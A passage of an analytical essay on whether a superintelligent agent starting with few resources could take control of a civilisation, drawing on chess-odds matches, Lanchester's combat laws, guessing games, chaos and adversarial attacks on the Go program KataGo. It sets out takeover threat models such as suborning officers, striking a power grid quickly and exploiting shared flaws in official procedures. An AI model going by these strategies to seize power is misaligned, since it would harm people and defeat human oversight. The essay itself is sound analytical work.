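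Even the results in favour of market selection offer limited encouragement to an agent trying to catch up with a civilisation. They show who ends up with the money eventually, which at Ann's slower rate would take longer than most careers. They also apply to traders who keep to the rules of the market, and a government that was losing its treasury to a single trader could change those rules.

The Medallion fund is the best-known case of an advantage that was real but stopped growing. Renaissance Technologies, an American firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, runs the fund by trading on statistical patterns in prices. The fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). At even 60% a year, $1 million would compound to more than $1 trillion in thirty years. The fund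 never grew that large because only a limited amount of money could be traded profitably on those patterns, so the firm paid out its profits and kept the fund to around $10 billion.

A trader who buys a lot of something pushes up its price, even in the coin game. When Ann is as rich as Bob, a ticket paying $1 on heads costs her 55 cents instead of 50, and her wealth grows by an average of about 0.5% per toss instead of about 2%. She can still take the rest of Bob's money, because he will accept bets of any size. Medallion's managers had no such opponent, and although they became extremely rich, they didn't gain control of any army.

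### Playing chess a piece down

Stronger chess players traditionally even up a game by giving "odds", which means starting with a piece missing. The Elo rating is a good measure of chess skill. A player rated 400 points above another should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. Grandmasters usually have ratings of 2500 or more.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal described playing Stockfish 14, a chess program rated at about 3550, after removing some of its pieces. With a rating of about 1100, titotal would have a nominal one in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game. Stockfish lost about nine games in ten without its queen and won about half without its bishops. When it was missing only a rook, titotal lost around 20 games before getting a draw, and played about 30 more before winning one. When it was missing only a knight,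 Stockfish won every game.

titotal won by exchanging pieces. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, so a full side has 39 points and a side without its queen has 30. Once both players have lost all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18. The human's lead has grown from 30% to 50%, and the program has fewer pieces with which to set traps. An extra rook helped titotal much less, because a rook usually stays shut in its corner until late in the game. By then Stockfish had normally won back most of the difference.

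The experiment was a reply to the argument that nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent, and it refutes that argument as stated. It is a poor guide to how much extra material makes up for a given gap in skill, because Stockfish selects moves by how they fare against the best replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect play, so its method does not favour the move most likely to confuse a weak human. titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better at rook odds by setting traps that a particular opponent would fall into.

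The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, later built versions that do something similar. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the ordinary program had played worse the more of its pieces they removed. Without its bishops, it played as if they were still on the board and neglected the weaknesses in its pawns. In March 2024 it lost 7–3 at knight odds to the Czech grandmaster David Navara, according to VnExpress's *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*.

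The developers then trained it further on knight-odds games against a program that imitated strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The new version beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a change to how the program looks ahead, which added about another 150 Elo points against humans online. Before 2023, even the best programs couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds. How far an agent can model an opponent's mistakes outside a board game depends on what it can know.

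These programs became strong enough to trouble the best players in the world, at least in fast games. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports on a match at knight odds against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players of blitz chess, in which each side has only a few minutes. Other players from the world's top fifty had scored 4% in 80 earlier games. Nakamura later tried rook odds, but the larger handicap helped him less than he expected (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

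Humans did better in slower games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event where club and master-level players had 90 minutes each, with prize money as an incentive to play seriously. In a later contest, Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight, which is a larger handicap for Leela than starting without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first titled player to win more than half the points over 30 blitz games with this handicap. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong succeeded.

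| Missing from Leela's side | Human's time, plus extra per move | Human opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 60 minutes, 30 seconds | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | 3 minutes, 2 seconds | Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, 2 seconds | Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, 30 seconds | 17 players with an average rating of 2166, November 2025 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
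| Queen, for the human's knight | 3 minutes, 1 second | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Lost 14–20 |

Benjamin was 60 and rated 2473, well below Nakamura, but he had an hour and Nakamura had three minutes. Leela Chess Zero compared Leela's results at rook odds in blitz and slow games, and estimated that the extra time was worth about 600 Elo points to the humans. Leela moved quickly in both. Any figure for how many rating points a rook is worth is therefore misleading without a time limit. The same page estimates that in slow chess, a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds and one rated about 2600 at knight odds.

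A contest between the agent and a civilisation may be fast or slow. An attack on a power grid could be over before a cabinet has met, while a slow accumulation of money and influence gives opponents years to notice and think. The agent would prefer to keep the decisive part fast if it could.

In Jerusalem, every human who won a game scored at least 97% for accuracy in that game, on a measure that compares a player's moves with a strong program's choices. Some players lost with scores above 90%. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponent made a serious mistake, then won through a series of smaller mistakes. The knight bot's opponents also had trouble finishing games, and in the queen-for-knight contest they needed more than 70 moves on average to win.

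Extra material is also worth less to a player who can't use it. titotal quotes an estimate by Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who reported the Nakamura matches, that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an international master but only about 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon blunder a piece anyway. An irrational civilisation may be similarly unable to use its advantage. Its army is worth less if the government can't decide where to send it, so the civilisation's total resources are a poor measure of the handicap facing the agent.

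### Where the chess results stop applying

A rate measured for a small handicap can be badly wrong for a large one. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* used an estimate of about 200 Elo points per pawn to calculate the effect of a missing queen. It calculated that AlphaZero, an earlier self-taught program, would drop from a rating of about 3500 to about 1500 without its queen, and concluded that a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably crush it.

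But by the end of 2025, the Leela Chess Zero project reported that a human needed to be close to international master strength, roughly 2400, just to break even with its queen-odds bot in blitz. Nakamura only drew a match against that bot in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz. The prediction would probably be less wrong for slow games. But the value of a pawn in a balanced game between strong players is a poor guide to a game in which one side has no queen and is played by a program that has learned what mistakes humans make.

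Leela's victories don't show that enough intelligence overcomes any handicap, because with a large enough one it can lose even to a near-beginner. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects online games at much larger odds, with the caveat that the figures are probably biased in Leela's favour. In the discussion beneath it, someone who had played only about 15 normal games of chess described beating the bot, after around ten attempts, when it had no bishops or knights. By the endgame Leela had so few pieces left that the player could check every move it might make and stay safe against all of them.

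Even that handicap leaves Leela with 27 points of material against 39. The largest handicap on the list, a queen and both rooks, leaves it with 20, about half its opponent's total. No chess position gives one side a millionth of the other's material, so nobody has tested a program at that disadvantage. The evidence on how much skill can make up for fewer resources therefore falls far short of covering an agent that starts with ordinary savings.

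Chess also leaves out most of what a weak party would try first. titotal points out that the real world has secrets, betrayal, new technology and many more possible strategies, all of which should favour the cleverer side. A chess player can't win over the opponent's pieces or delay the game until they have more of their own. But a human playing against a computer also can't call on thousands of neighbours with their own pieces, or switch the computer off. Some of these missing options would help the agent and others would help the civilisation. How much they would help depends on whether the civilisation knows that it has an opponent.

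### Fighting a larger force

If the agent ends up in open battle, it may have to make up for small numbers with quality. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a theory of this trade-off in 1914 to explain why modern weapons made it so much more valuable to concentrate forces.

Suppose that *A* agents fight *B* opponents, and that everyone can shoot at anyone on the other side. Each agent puts opponents out of action at rate *α*, and each opponent puts agents out of action at rate *β*. The losses are then

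d*B*/d*t* = −*αA* and d*A*/d*t* = −*βB*.

Multiplying the first equation by *βB* and the second by *αA* makes their right-hand sides identical, so their left-hand sides are equal too. This means *αA*² − *βB*² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, the agents still have fighters left when the opponents have none. If it is zero, both sides run out together.

Under Lanchester's square law, an army's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If 1,000 agents face 100,000 opponents, each agent has to be 100², or 10,000, times as effective as each opponent to make the battle even. Numbers count twice because a larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire across more people, which puts each of them in less danger.

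The linear law describes a fight in which the larger side can't use all its people at once. In a narrow mountain pass, for example, perhaps only ten people on each side can fight while the rest wait. The outcome then depends on how *αA* compares with *βB*, so each of the 1,000 agents has to be 100 times as effective as each opponent. The same law holds when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force then offers more targets and loses people faster.

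Under the square law, the agents also need a much smaller advantage in effectiveness if they can fight their opponents separately. If the 100,000 arrive in 100 groups of 1,000, each fighting to the end before the next appears, the sum of the squares of their numbers is 100 million instead of 10 billion. The agents then need to be 100 times as effective instead of 10,000. With ten groups of 10,000, they need to be 1,000 times as effective. A divided civilisation can therefore lose most of its advantage in numbers even if every soldier fights well, although it would have to keep sending separate groups after the first few had been destroyed.

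These laws fit some real battles better than others. J. H. Engel found in 1954 that the square law closely followed American troop strength in the battle of Iwo Jima. But he had no daily figures for the Japanese side, and he estimated the loss rates from the same battle, so the test was not very demanding. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes used daily records from both sides of two large Second World War battles, Kursk and the Ardennes, and reported in 2004 that none of the laws' basic versions fitted well.

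It's easy to see why. The equations assume that everyone is within range and that each fighter stays equally effective, whereas real units hide, dig in, run short of ammunition and receive reinforcements. Real armies also tend to retreat or surrender long before they have lost everyone. A force that can frighten its enemy into giving up may therefore win without anything like the advantage that the laws demand. (Small forces have sometimes conquered large states, though local allies often supplied much of the manpower.)

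The larger difficulty is finding a source for an advantage of 10,000 times, or even 100. Good judgement helps a soldier choose when and where to shoot, but it doesn't make a rifle fire 100 times as fast. An advantage that large would have to come from better weapons, and an agent with a weak start would not start with the factories, materials and workers needed to make them.

### Asking where a rate came from

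People who claim that a small but brilliant force could win often assume that an advantage seen in a fairly even contest can be scaled up to overcome an enormous disadvantage. For example, they might say that a mind 100 times better at planning can beat 100 times as many people, without saying what it was planning or how many people it faced when its ability was measured. In a battle under the square law, being 100 times as effective would only make up for being outnumbered ten to one. Such claims are easier to judge when they include the size of the disadvantage at which the advantage was measured and whether the stronger side had time to learn or respond.

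A lone rational human would rarely have a better edge than Ann's 60% against 58%, and at one bet a day would need a whole working life to catch up with a single opponent who started a million times richer and never learned. The lone transhuman might find edges large enough to become very rich within a few years, but to face an army it would have to recruit other people to fight. The copies could form their own army if they had enough weapons and enough machines to run on. Under the square law, doubling their number would help them as much as making each one four times as effective.

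## What the agent can know and predict

Ann could beat Bob because she knew how often the coin landed heads. An agent that wants to control a civilisation needs to know much more, including how officials, soldiers and voters will react to its actions. It can work out some of this by reasoning, but it has to observe the rest, some of which nobody can know in advance.

### Guessing what others will guess

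Suppose a large group of people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and a prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. The average can't exceed 100, so two thirds of it can't exceed about 67, and a sensible player won't go higher than that. If everyone reasons this way, two thirds of the average can't exceed about 44, so nobody should go above 44. Repeating the argument brings the limit down to 0. Everyone choosing 0 is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices where no player could gain by being the only one to change.

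But 0 is a good choice only if nearly everyone else follows the argument to its end. If the average is 36, the winning number is 24, and a player who says 0 loses to anyone who says a number from 1 to 47.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) tested this version of the game on 67 people in four groups, with a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) per round. The average choice in the first round was 36.73. Nobody chose 0, and the best choice would have been about 25.

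Nagel explained the results by how many steps ahead people think. A player who doesn't think about the others at all picks 50, or picks at random, which averages 50. Someone one step ahead expects this and picks two thirds of 50, which is about 33. Someone two steps ahead expects the others to pick 33 and picks 22. A player who thinks *n* steps ahead picks 50 × (2/3)ⁿ. The guesses clustered around one and two steps, and at most a tenth of the players thought three or more steps ahead.

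An agent that thought ten steps ahead would pick about 0.9 and lose to people who thought only two steps ahead. To win, it would have to know how many steps ahead the others think. It can't deduce that from the rules, which are the same whether the players are game theorists or ten-year-olds.

The players also chose lower numbers as they gained experience. By the fourth round, the averages in the four groups had fallen to between 3 and 17, so even perfect knowledge of how people play the first round would soon have been out of date. Even then, 0 was never the best choice. The most common choice in each round stayed about two steps below the previous round's average, so a player who noticed this could have kept guessing well.

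An agent that expects a government to respond sensibly can fail like the player who says 0. It might make a threat that any sensible government would give in to, but this government might be too proud or too divided to do so. A civilisation's irrationality therefore helps the agent only when the errors are regular enough to predict. The chess programs that won at knight odds had learned from many games against an imitation of human play, but no comparable record exists of how modern governments respond to an attempted takeover by a superhuman mind.

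### How far thought can replace evidence

A sufficiently intelligent agent might need very little evidence if it used that evidence well. Yudkowsky argued this in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. After about a month and a half, the people of Earth have a picture of 4,194,304 bits, which they study for ten years before the next one arrives.

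The humans work out much of the physics of the aliens' universe from a handful of these pictures. Later they work out the psychology of the aliens, who are much slower and not very bright, and they eventually gain the power to act in the aliens' world unnoticed. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, counting from when the aliens start trying to talk to them.

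Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam feed would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

He grants that one bit of evidence can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. The limit is still high, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility in a million, and each picture in the story contains four million bits. But evidence narrows the possibilities this quickly only when each answer splits them evenly. Once a few frames have shown that an apple falls with constant acceleration, the thousandth frame adds almost nothing.

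Evidence also matters more in the story than the moral suggests. After ten years of work on the first picture, Earth's scientists still have two leading theories, and they can reject one only when the second picture starts to arrive. After the third picture, they have to make a major change to the remaining theory. The humans also learn from the aliens' experiments by reading their scientific papers. Much of the humans' advantage comes from speed, since they have half a billion years to work while the aliens have three days.

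In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist considers what a video of two falling apples would show. According to Newton, all masses attract each other, but the attraction between two apples half a metre apart is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. The video therefore shows them accelerating towards the ground side by side, without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton. To measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a ball weighing about 160 kg, an extremely sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

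General relativity is even harder to detect. Some of the main evidence for it was that Mercury's orbit shifts about a hundredth of a degree more per century than Newton's theory predicts. The physicist also included pictures of an apple and some grass for readers to study, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without using either theory of gravity.

One commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that general relativity might seem no more complicated than Newton's theory to a mind that was much better at mathematics. Yudkowsky had also claimed only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, not that it would know the theory was true, so the two positions are closer than they look. An agent can identify the right theory as a candidate by reasoning, but it needs evidence to tell which candidate is right. If its plan works under only one of ten plausible theories,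 it still has to find out which of them is true, although a clever agent will need fewer experiments because it will choose more informative ones.

In 2026 Yudkowsky argued more generally that clever people have often done things that seemed impossible, so our failure to see how a superintelligence could do something is poor evidence that it can't. He conceded that even a superintelligence could not travel between galaxies much faster than light. The argument is a good reason to distrust confident lists of what a superintelligence can't do. But we hear about seemingly impossible feats that succeeded much more often than about those that failed, so we can't judge from a few striking successes how likely the next attempt is to work.

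### Slow experiments, secrets and scattered facts

An agent that thinks faster still has to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose it has narrowed the explanation of some physical process down to a million possibilities, and each experiment takes three months and gives a yes-or-no answer. Even if it chooses every experiment perfectly, it needs twenty, which will take five years if it runs them one after another. If it can choose all twenty in advance, it can run them at the same time and finish in three months, but then it needs twenty laboratories. Computer simulations can replace some experiments, but only when the theory behind them is already accurate enough.

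Other facts are hard to learn because people hide them. An agent may infer from public records that a government has an emergency plan, and even guess roughly what the plan says. Inferring which officer has the authority to carry it out tonight, or whether anyone has begun to suspect the agent, is much harder. Officials may also not have made some decisions yet, in which case there is no secret to discover.

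A civilisation can also make itself unpredictable on purpose. If a guard rolls a ten-sided die to choose between ten routes, nobody who can't see the die can predict the route correctly more than one time in ten on average. The guard doesn't have to be clever. An agent that gets a camera into the guardroom can do better, but only because it can see the roll.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather all the knowledge an economy uses. Much of it consists of small facts about particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship is leaving half empty. Millions of people each know a few of these facts, and many of the facts change before anyone could report them, so even a more intelligent planner would not have them.

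Hayek also thought prices solve much of this problem, because they let people respond to a shortage without knowing its cause. An outsider can read prices as well as anyone else, so the scattered knowledge is less of an obstacle to an agent that wants to get rich. But the agent can't learn from market prices whether the soldiers at a particular base would obey an order from a new ruler. For that, it would need to talk to people who know the soldiers, or to have many observers of its own.

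### Errors that grow

Even an agent that knew all the relevant facts could rarely know them exactly, and in systems that scientists call chaotic, a tiny error soon ruins a prediction. Jeffrey Heninger works through an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.

Imagine a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and separated from the others by gaps *L* of 5 cm. The ball usually hits a disc slightly off centre. If its path would have passed the centre at a distance *b*, it strikes the surface at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ. A small error d*b* in the path therefore causes an error dθ in the angle, with

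d*b* = *R* cos θ dθ.

The ball bounces off at the same angle it arrived, so its new direction is wrong by 2dθ. After crossing the gap to the next disc, it is off course by at least 2*L* dθ. Since cos θ is never more than 1, this is at least 2*L*/*R* times the original error. With these measurements, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

Suppose we know the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so we can no longer predict whether the ball will hit the next disc.

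Better instruments help only a little. If we knew the ball's starting position to within a hundredth of a millimetre, we would lose track of it after about five bounces. Measuring the position 100,000 times more precisely, to the width of an atom, would let us track it for only about seven more bounces. Quantum mechanics limits any further gain, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

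The weather is chaotic too. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) notes that detailed forecasts more than about ten days ahead do worse than the historical averages for that place. An umbrella seller can still use those averages to plan for a wet spring without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day in March. In harder cases the averages change unpredictably, so past records are a poor guide.

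It is unclear how much of this applies to people. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder to control a person precisely for a long time, though they say the question is partly unsolved. Some individual nerve cells can behave chaotically, but that doesn't show that a general's decision depends on them. Many human decisions are easy to predict in practice because people have jobs, habits and rules to follow.

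### Steering what nobody can predict

Heninger acknowledges that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers, and do it again. They avoid the parts of the table where the ball's path is chaotic.

In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, critics disputed its larger conclusion about the limits of intelligence. One argued that predicting a system is different from controlling it, and that someone who can correct a process quickly needs only a rough idea of where it is going. For example, the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is highly chaotic, but fast control systems can hold it in place. Another commenter pointed out that a player could guide the ball by hand.

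In the pinball example, fast corrections work so well because they stop errors from growing large. Suppose a player can see the ball and nudge it to within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path after every bounce. The error grows to half a millimetre by the next bounce, when the player corrects it again, so the ball can stay on course indefinitely. If the player can correct it only after every fifth bounce, the error reaches about 31 cm between corrections, and the ball is lost.

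The critics are right that chaos doesn't prevent control, but this kind of control has requirements that a long-range forecast doesn't. The player has to keep watching the ball, reach it quickly and push it hard enough, without anyone stopping them. An agent steering a country would also need good information and people or machines that could act on it, and every correction would give somebody a chance to notice the agent.

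An agent can avoid some of this work by choosing plans that succeed in many possible futures. Savings, for example, are useful whoever wins the next election. An agent that only wants to wreck a civilisation also needs to predict and correct far less than one that wants to keep it working and rule it, just as someone who only wants to smash the pinball table doesn't need to know where the ball will go.

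### Losing to a weaker player

In all these cases the agent lacks information about the world. It can also fail when it has all the relevant facts, because its judgement has a flaw it doesn't know about. The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The best Go programs have long been far stronger than any human.

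In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their attacker played a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how that copy would respond to any position. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

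The attacker lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often did not predict a loss until one move before the capture.

More thinking time reduced the problem but did not remove it. When KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help. He won even after giving a KataGo program a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

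KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. The original attacker then won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo, using a slightly different version of the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on newer versions of KataGo and also tested two other defences. For one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the original kind caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against the finished programs. The table shows the results when the defending program searched 65,536 positions per move.

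| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

All three attackers used some form of the ring. After the nine rounds of training, KataGo beat every attacker it had already met and was harder for new ones to beat. One new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues concluded that defending against any particular attack takes little compute, but that none of the defences they tested stopped an opponent who could keep looking for new attacks.

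An agent that is much better than its opponents on average can therefore still have a weakness that a poor player can exploit. The attacker beats KataGo because that is its one skill, although it loses to the amateur, whom KataGo would beat. Going by average strength, we would wrongly expect KataGo to beat the attacker easily.

This is some comfort to a civilisation facing a superior mind, but the attackers had advantages that the civilisation might lack. They could practise as often as they liked against a copy of their opponent that learned nothing from losing. A civilisation might have no such copy and only one chance. Humans also understand the ring easily once someone explains it. An agent that learned as readily might fall for such a trick only once, though one bad loss could be enough to decide a contest for control of a civilisation.

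The agent could use the same method against the civilisation. If thousands of offices follow one procedure, the agent could practise on a copy of it and, if it finds a flaw, exploit that flaw in every office. A society whose offices follow different procedures would be harder to defeat with a single trick, even if most of those procedures were worse.

### Plans with nothing left to learn

The usual mistake on this subject is to confuse intelligence with knowledge, and to assume that a brilliant agent already knows everything its plan requires. A sign of this is a plan with no step at which the agent learns anything. For example, "It works out which generals are disloyal, offers each of them what he wants, and takes the capital in a night" leaves out how the agent learned who was disloyal and what each of them wanted.

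In a better version, the agent approaches one officer with a harmless request, sees how he responds, and revises its opinion of the others. We can then ask how long this would take, how many officers it could approach at once, and what would happen if one of them reported it. The plan may still work, but it now takes months and carries a risk of discovery at every meeting.

The lone human would learn at an ordinary pace and would rarely know anything important that the authorities couldn't also find out. The lone transhuman would learn far more from each observation, but it would still have to wait for experiments to finish and could watch only a few places at once. The copies could watch thousands of places and run many experiments at the same time. However, they would probably share blind spots, so a civilisation that captured one copy could test tactics on it and use what the tests revealed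 against all the others.

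## Which side can act together

A civilisation that found a weakness in one captured copy would still need soldiers and officials to act on the discovery. Against a small group of agents, it would start with nearly all the money, weapons and people, but these would be of little use if everyone waited for somebody else to take the risks. Rational agents can have the same problem, and some people think theirs would be worse.

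### Whether rational people would fight

Yudkowsky took up this worry in *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* (2009), which imagines barbarians who know nothing about probability theory attacking a country of Bayesians, people who form their beliefs by its rules. The barbarians expect a reward in the afterlife for courage, obey their leader without question, and burn anyone who holds back supplies. The Bayesians see no reward in dying. They lose because each of them hopes that others will fight, and each keeps a little food from the army on the grounds that such a small amount won't lose the war.

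Suppose a town of 1,000 adults needs 200 soldiers to be certain of holding off an attack, and each missing soldier lowers its chances by half a percentage point. A quarter of the soldiers will die in the fighting. If the town falls, the attackers will massacre half of its people. Volunteering cuts a person's own risk of dying in a massacre by about a quarter of a percentage point but adds a 25% risk of dying in battle. If everyone is selfish and reasons this way, nobody volunteers and 500 people die, whereas only about 50 would have died if 200 had volunteered.

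This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. Each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, but they all do worse if they all refuse than if they all cooperate.

Yudkowsky's first answer comes from decision theory. He would take only one box in Newcomb's problem, and for the same reason he denies that voters wasted their time in an election that ended 100,000 to 99,998, even though no single vote changed the result. If people who reason alike choose alike, they are in effect choosing between everybody fighting and nobody fighting. He believes two AIs using his kind of decision theory would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma even with completely different goals, provided that each knew the other's program, knew that the other knew its own, and so on.

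Ordinary people can't inspect each other's decision-making. A baker deciding whether to volunteer has little reason to think that 200 neighbours will reason the same way and make the same choice, and Yudkowsky accepts that humans don't meet the conditions of his theory. The theory works much better for copies of a single mind, because each copy can expect the others to do roughly what it would do in their place.

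His second answer is that rational people don't have to be selfish. In the example, a volunteer adds half a percentage point to the chance of saving 500 lives, which is worth 2.5 lives on average, at a cost of a quarter of their own. Anyone who values a neighbour's life at more than about a tenth of their own should therefore volunteer. The size of the country makes no difference to this. In a country a thousand times larger, one soldier has a thousandth of the effect on the outcome, but a thousand times as many lives depend on it. (A selfish person's reason to fight, by contrast, shrinks to almost nothing.)

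This is a good reply to the claim that rationality forbids sacrifice. It works only if people care about distant strangers as well as neighbours, though most wouldn't have to care very much. Yudkowsky expects that enough ordinary humans would volunteer if their schools didn't teach them that rational people betray each other. He may well be right, but then the army depends on loyalty people already had, and their rationality only has to not weaken that loyalty.

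### Lotteries, penalties and orders

If too few people volunteer, the town can draw lots. Before the draw, each adult has a one in five chance of becoming a soldier and so a 5% chance of dying, compared with 50% if nobody fights. Even a selfish person should therefore vote for the lottery. But after the draw, the 200 people chosen each face a 25% chance of dying and would be safer if they slipped away.

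Self-modifying AIs could solve this by rewriting themselves before the draw so that they would fight if selected. For humans, Yudkowsky suggests agreeing in advance to give the soldiers drugs for courage and to shoot those who run. In the example, the town would have to catch and shoot about a quarter of its deserters to make running as dangerous as fighting.

Such a penalty can work on ordinary people, but somebody has to carry it out, and the people guarding the soldiers need a reason to do their own job. A new conspiracy of clever people lacks the police, courts and payroll that a state already has, so it can't easily bind its members this way. Yudkowsky distinguishes his lottery from drafts that rulers impose for their own purposes, and thinks the Americans who fled to Canada to avoid the Vietnam draft were right. But his proposal also assumes that everyone would rather fight than surrender.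 In a real country some people would always prefer surrender, so even a lottery that most people wanted would involve forcing the rest.

The barbarians also use penalties, such as burning people who hold back supplies. Their religion may let them use penalties less often, because soldiers who expect paradise need fewer guards, but it does not give them a way to enforce cooperation that the Bayesians lack.

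Yudkowsky's last answer is that soldiers who all understood strategy would still follow their general's orders rather than each trying to improve on them. They would know that "an uncoordinated mob gets slaughtered". Unless they had a proven way of deciding together that worked better than following a captain, they would commit to following the captain, even when they privately disagreed.

Obeying the captain makes sense when acting together matters more than choosing the best plan. If there are two roads through a forest, a company is safer taking the slightly worse one together than splitting up. Obedience is harder to defend when the captain's order would get everyone killed. Soldiers could agree on exceptions for very bad orders, but a frightened soldier will be tempted to treat any dangerous order as a very bad one. Human armies have this problem however rational their members are, and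 copies of one mind would have less of it because they would disagree less often.

One reader of the essay accepted that perfectly rational people could fight, but thought this missed the practical problem that a society's ability to fight may fall before it rises as the society becomes more rational. The reader guessed that a country with the values and rationality of present-day Harvard would probably lose to one with those of thirteenth-century Mongolia, if the two were otherwise equal.

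Such a dip has a plausible explanation. Someone slightly more rational than their neighbours may notice that their own desertion won't lose the war, drop the custom against deserting, and never ask what would happen if others did the same. Someone even more rational would see what the custom was for and look for a replacement. But nobody in the discussion measured the dip, and another reader pointed out that rational societies tend to have better science and richer economies. Holding everything else equal removes these advantages from the comparison.

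The barbarians in the example are also suspiciously well organised. Irrationality helps a group fight only if its members' errors happen to lead them to fight together. A society with false beliefs might instead have three prophets who each claim to command the army, or everyone might go home because of an omen.

### Ninety villagers and a cabal

A lone rational person has a different problem, which is that they have no army to keep loyal. *How Irrationality Can Win*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with a village of ninety selfish people who elect a council of nine every year. Ten of the villagers form a cabal and agree to help one another. They are no more capable than anyone else, and they may even worship a jug of swamp water.

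In the first election, one cabal member wins a seat by luck. The next year, that member gives a campaign speech that also praises a second member, and people listen because the speaker is already on the council. The second member is elected and recommends a third. After a few years the cabal has a majority, and eventually nobody can win a seat without joining it.

The lucky start is fairly likely. If the village chose its council at random, the ten would have about a two in three chance of getting at least one seat in any given year. The cabal might not need the speeches either. Suppose that every villager casts nine votes, and the eighty outsiders scatter theirs at random. Each candidate then gets about eight votes from outsiders. If the ten cabal members all vote for one another, each gets another nine, making about 17 in total, compared with eight for a typical outsider. The cabal would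 probably take nearly every seat at the first attempt.

There are far more irrational people than rational ones, so irrational groups will usually form first, even if both kinds of people are equally good at forming groups. A rational person is therefore much more likely to face an irrational group alone than as a member of a rational one. The post's argument doesn't depend on irrational people cooperating better. Debates about an army of Bayesians against an army of barbarians skip the stage in which groups form by giving the Bayesians an army from the start.

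The post's real-life example is Delta Kappa Epsilon, an American college fraternity that the author says has produced six presidents and has branded new members with hot coat hangers. This is weak evidence, because members of a fraternity at leading universities often had rich families and other useful connections before they joined. The village example avoids this problem, because its members and outsiders differ only in whether they belong to the cabal.

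One commenter objected that a rational person would join the cabal if that was the best way to get what they wanted. That is correct, and the author listed joining among the solutions, along with pretending to share the group's beliefs, finding a more tolerant group, going it alone and starting a rational group. But the newcomer would be only one of eleven members. To get their way against the village, they would also have to get their way within the cabal, where the other ten have known each other for years.

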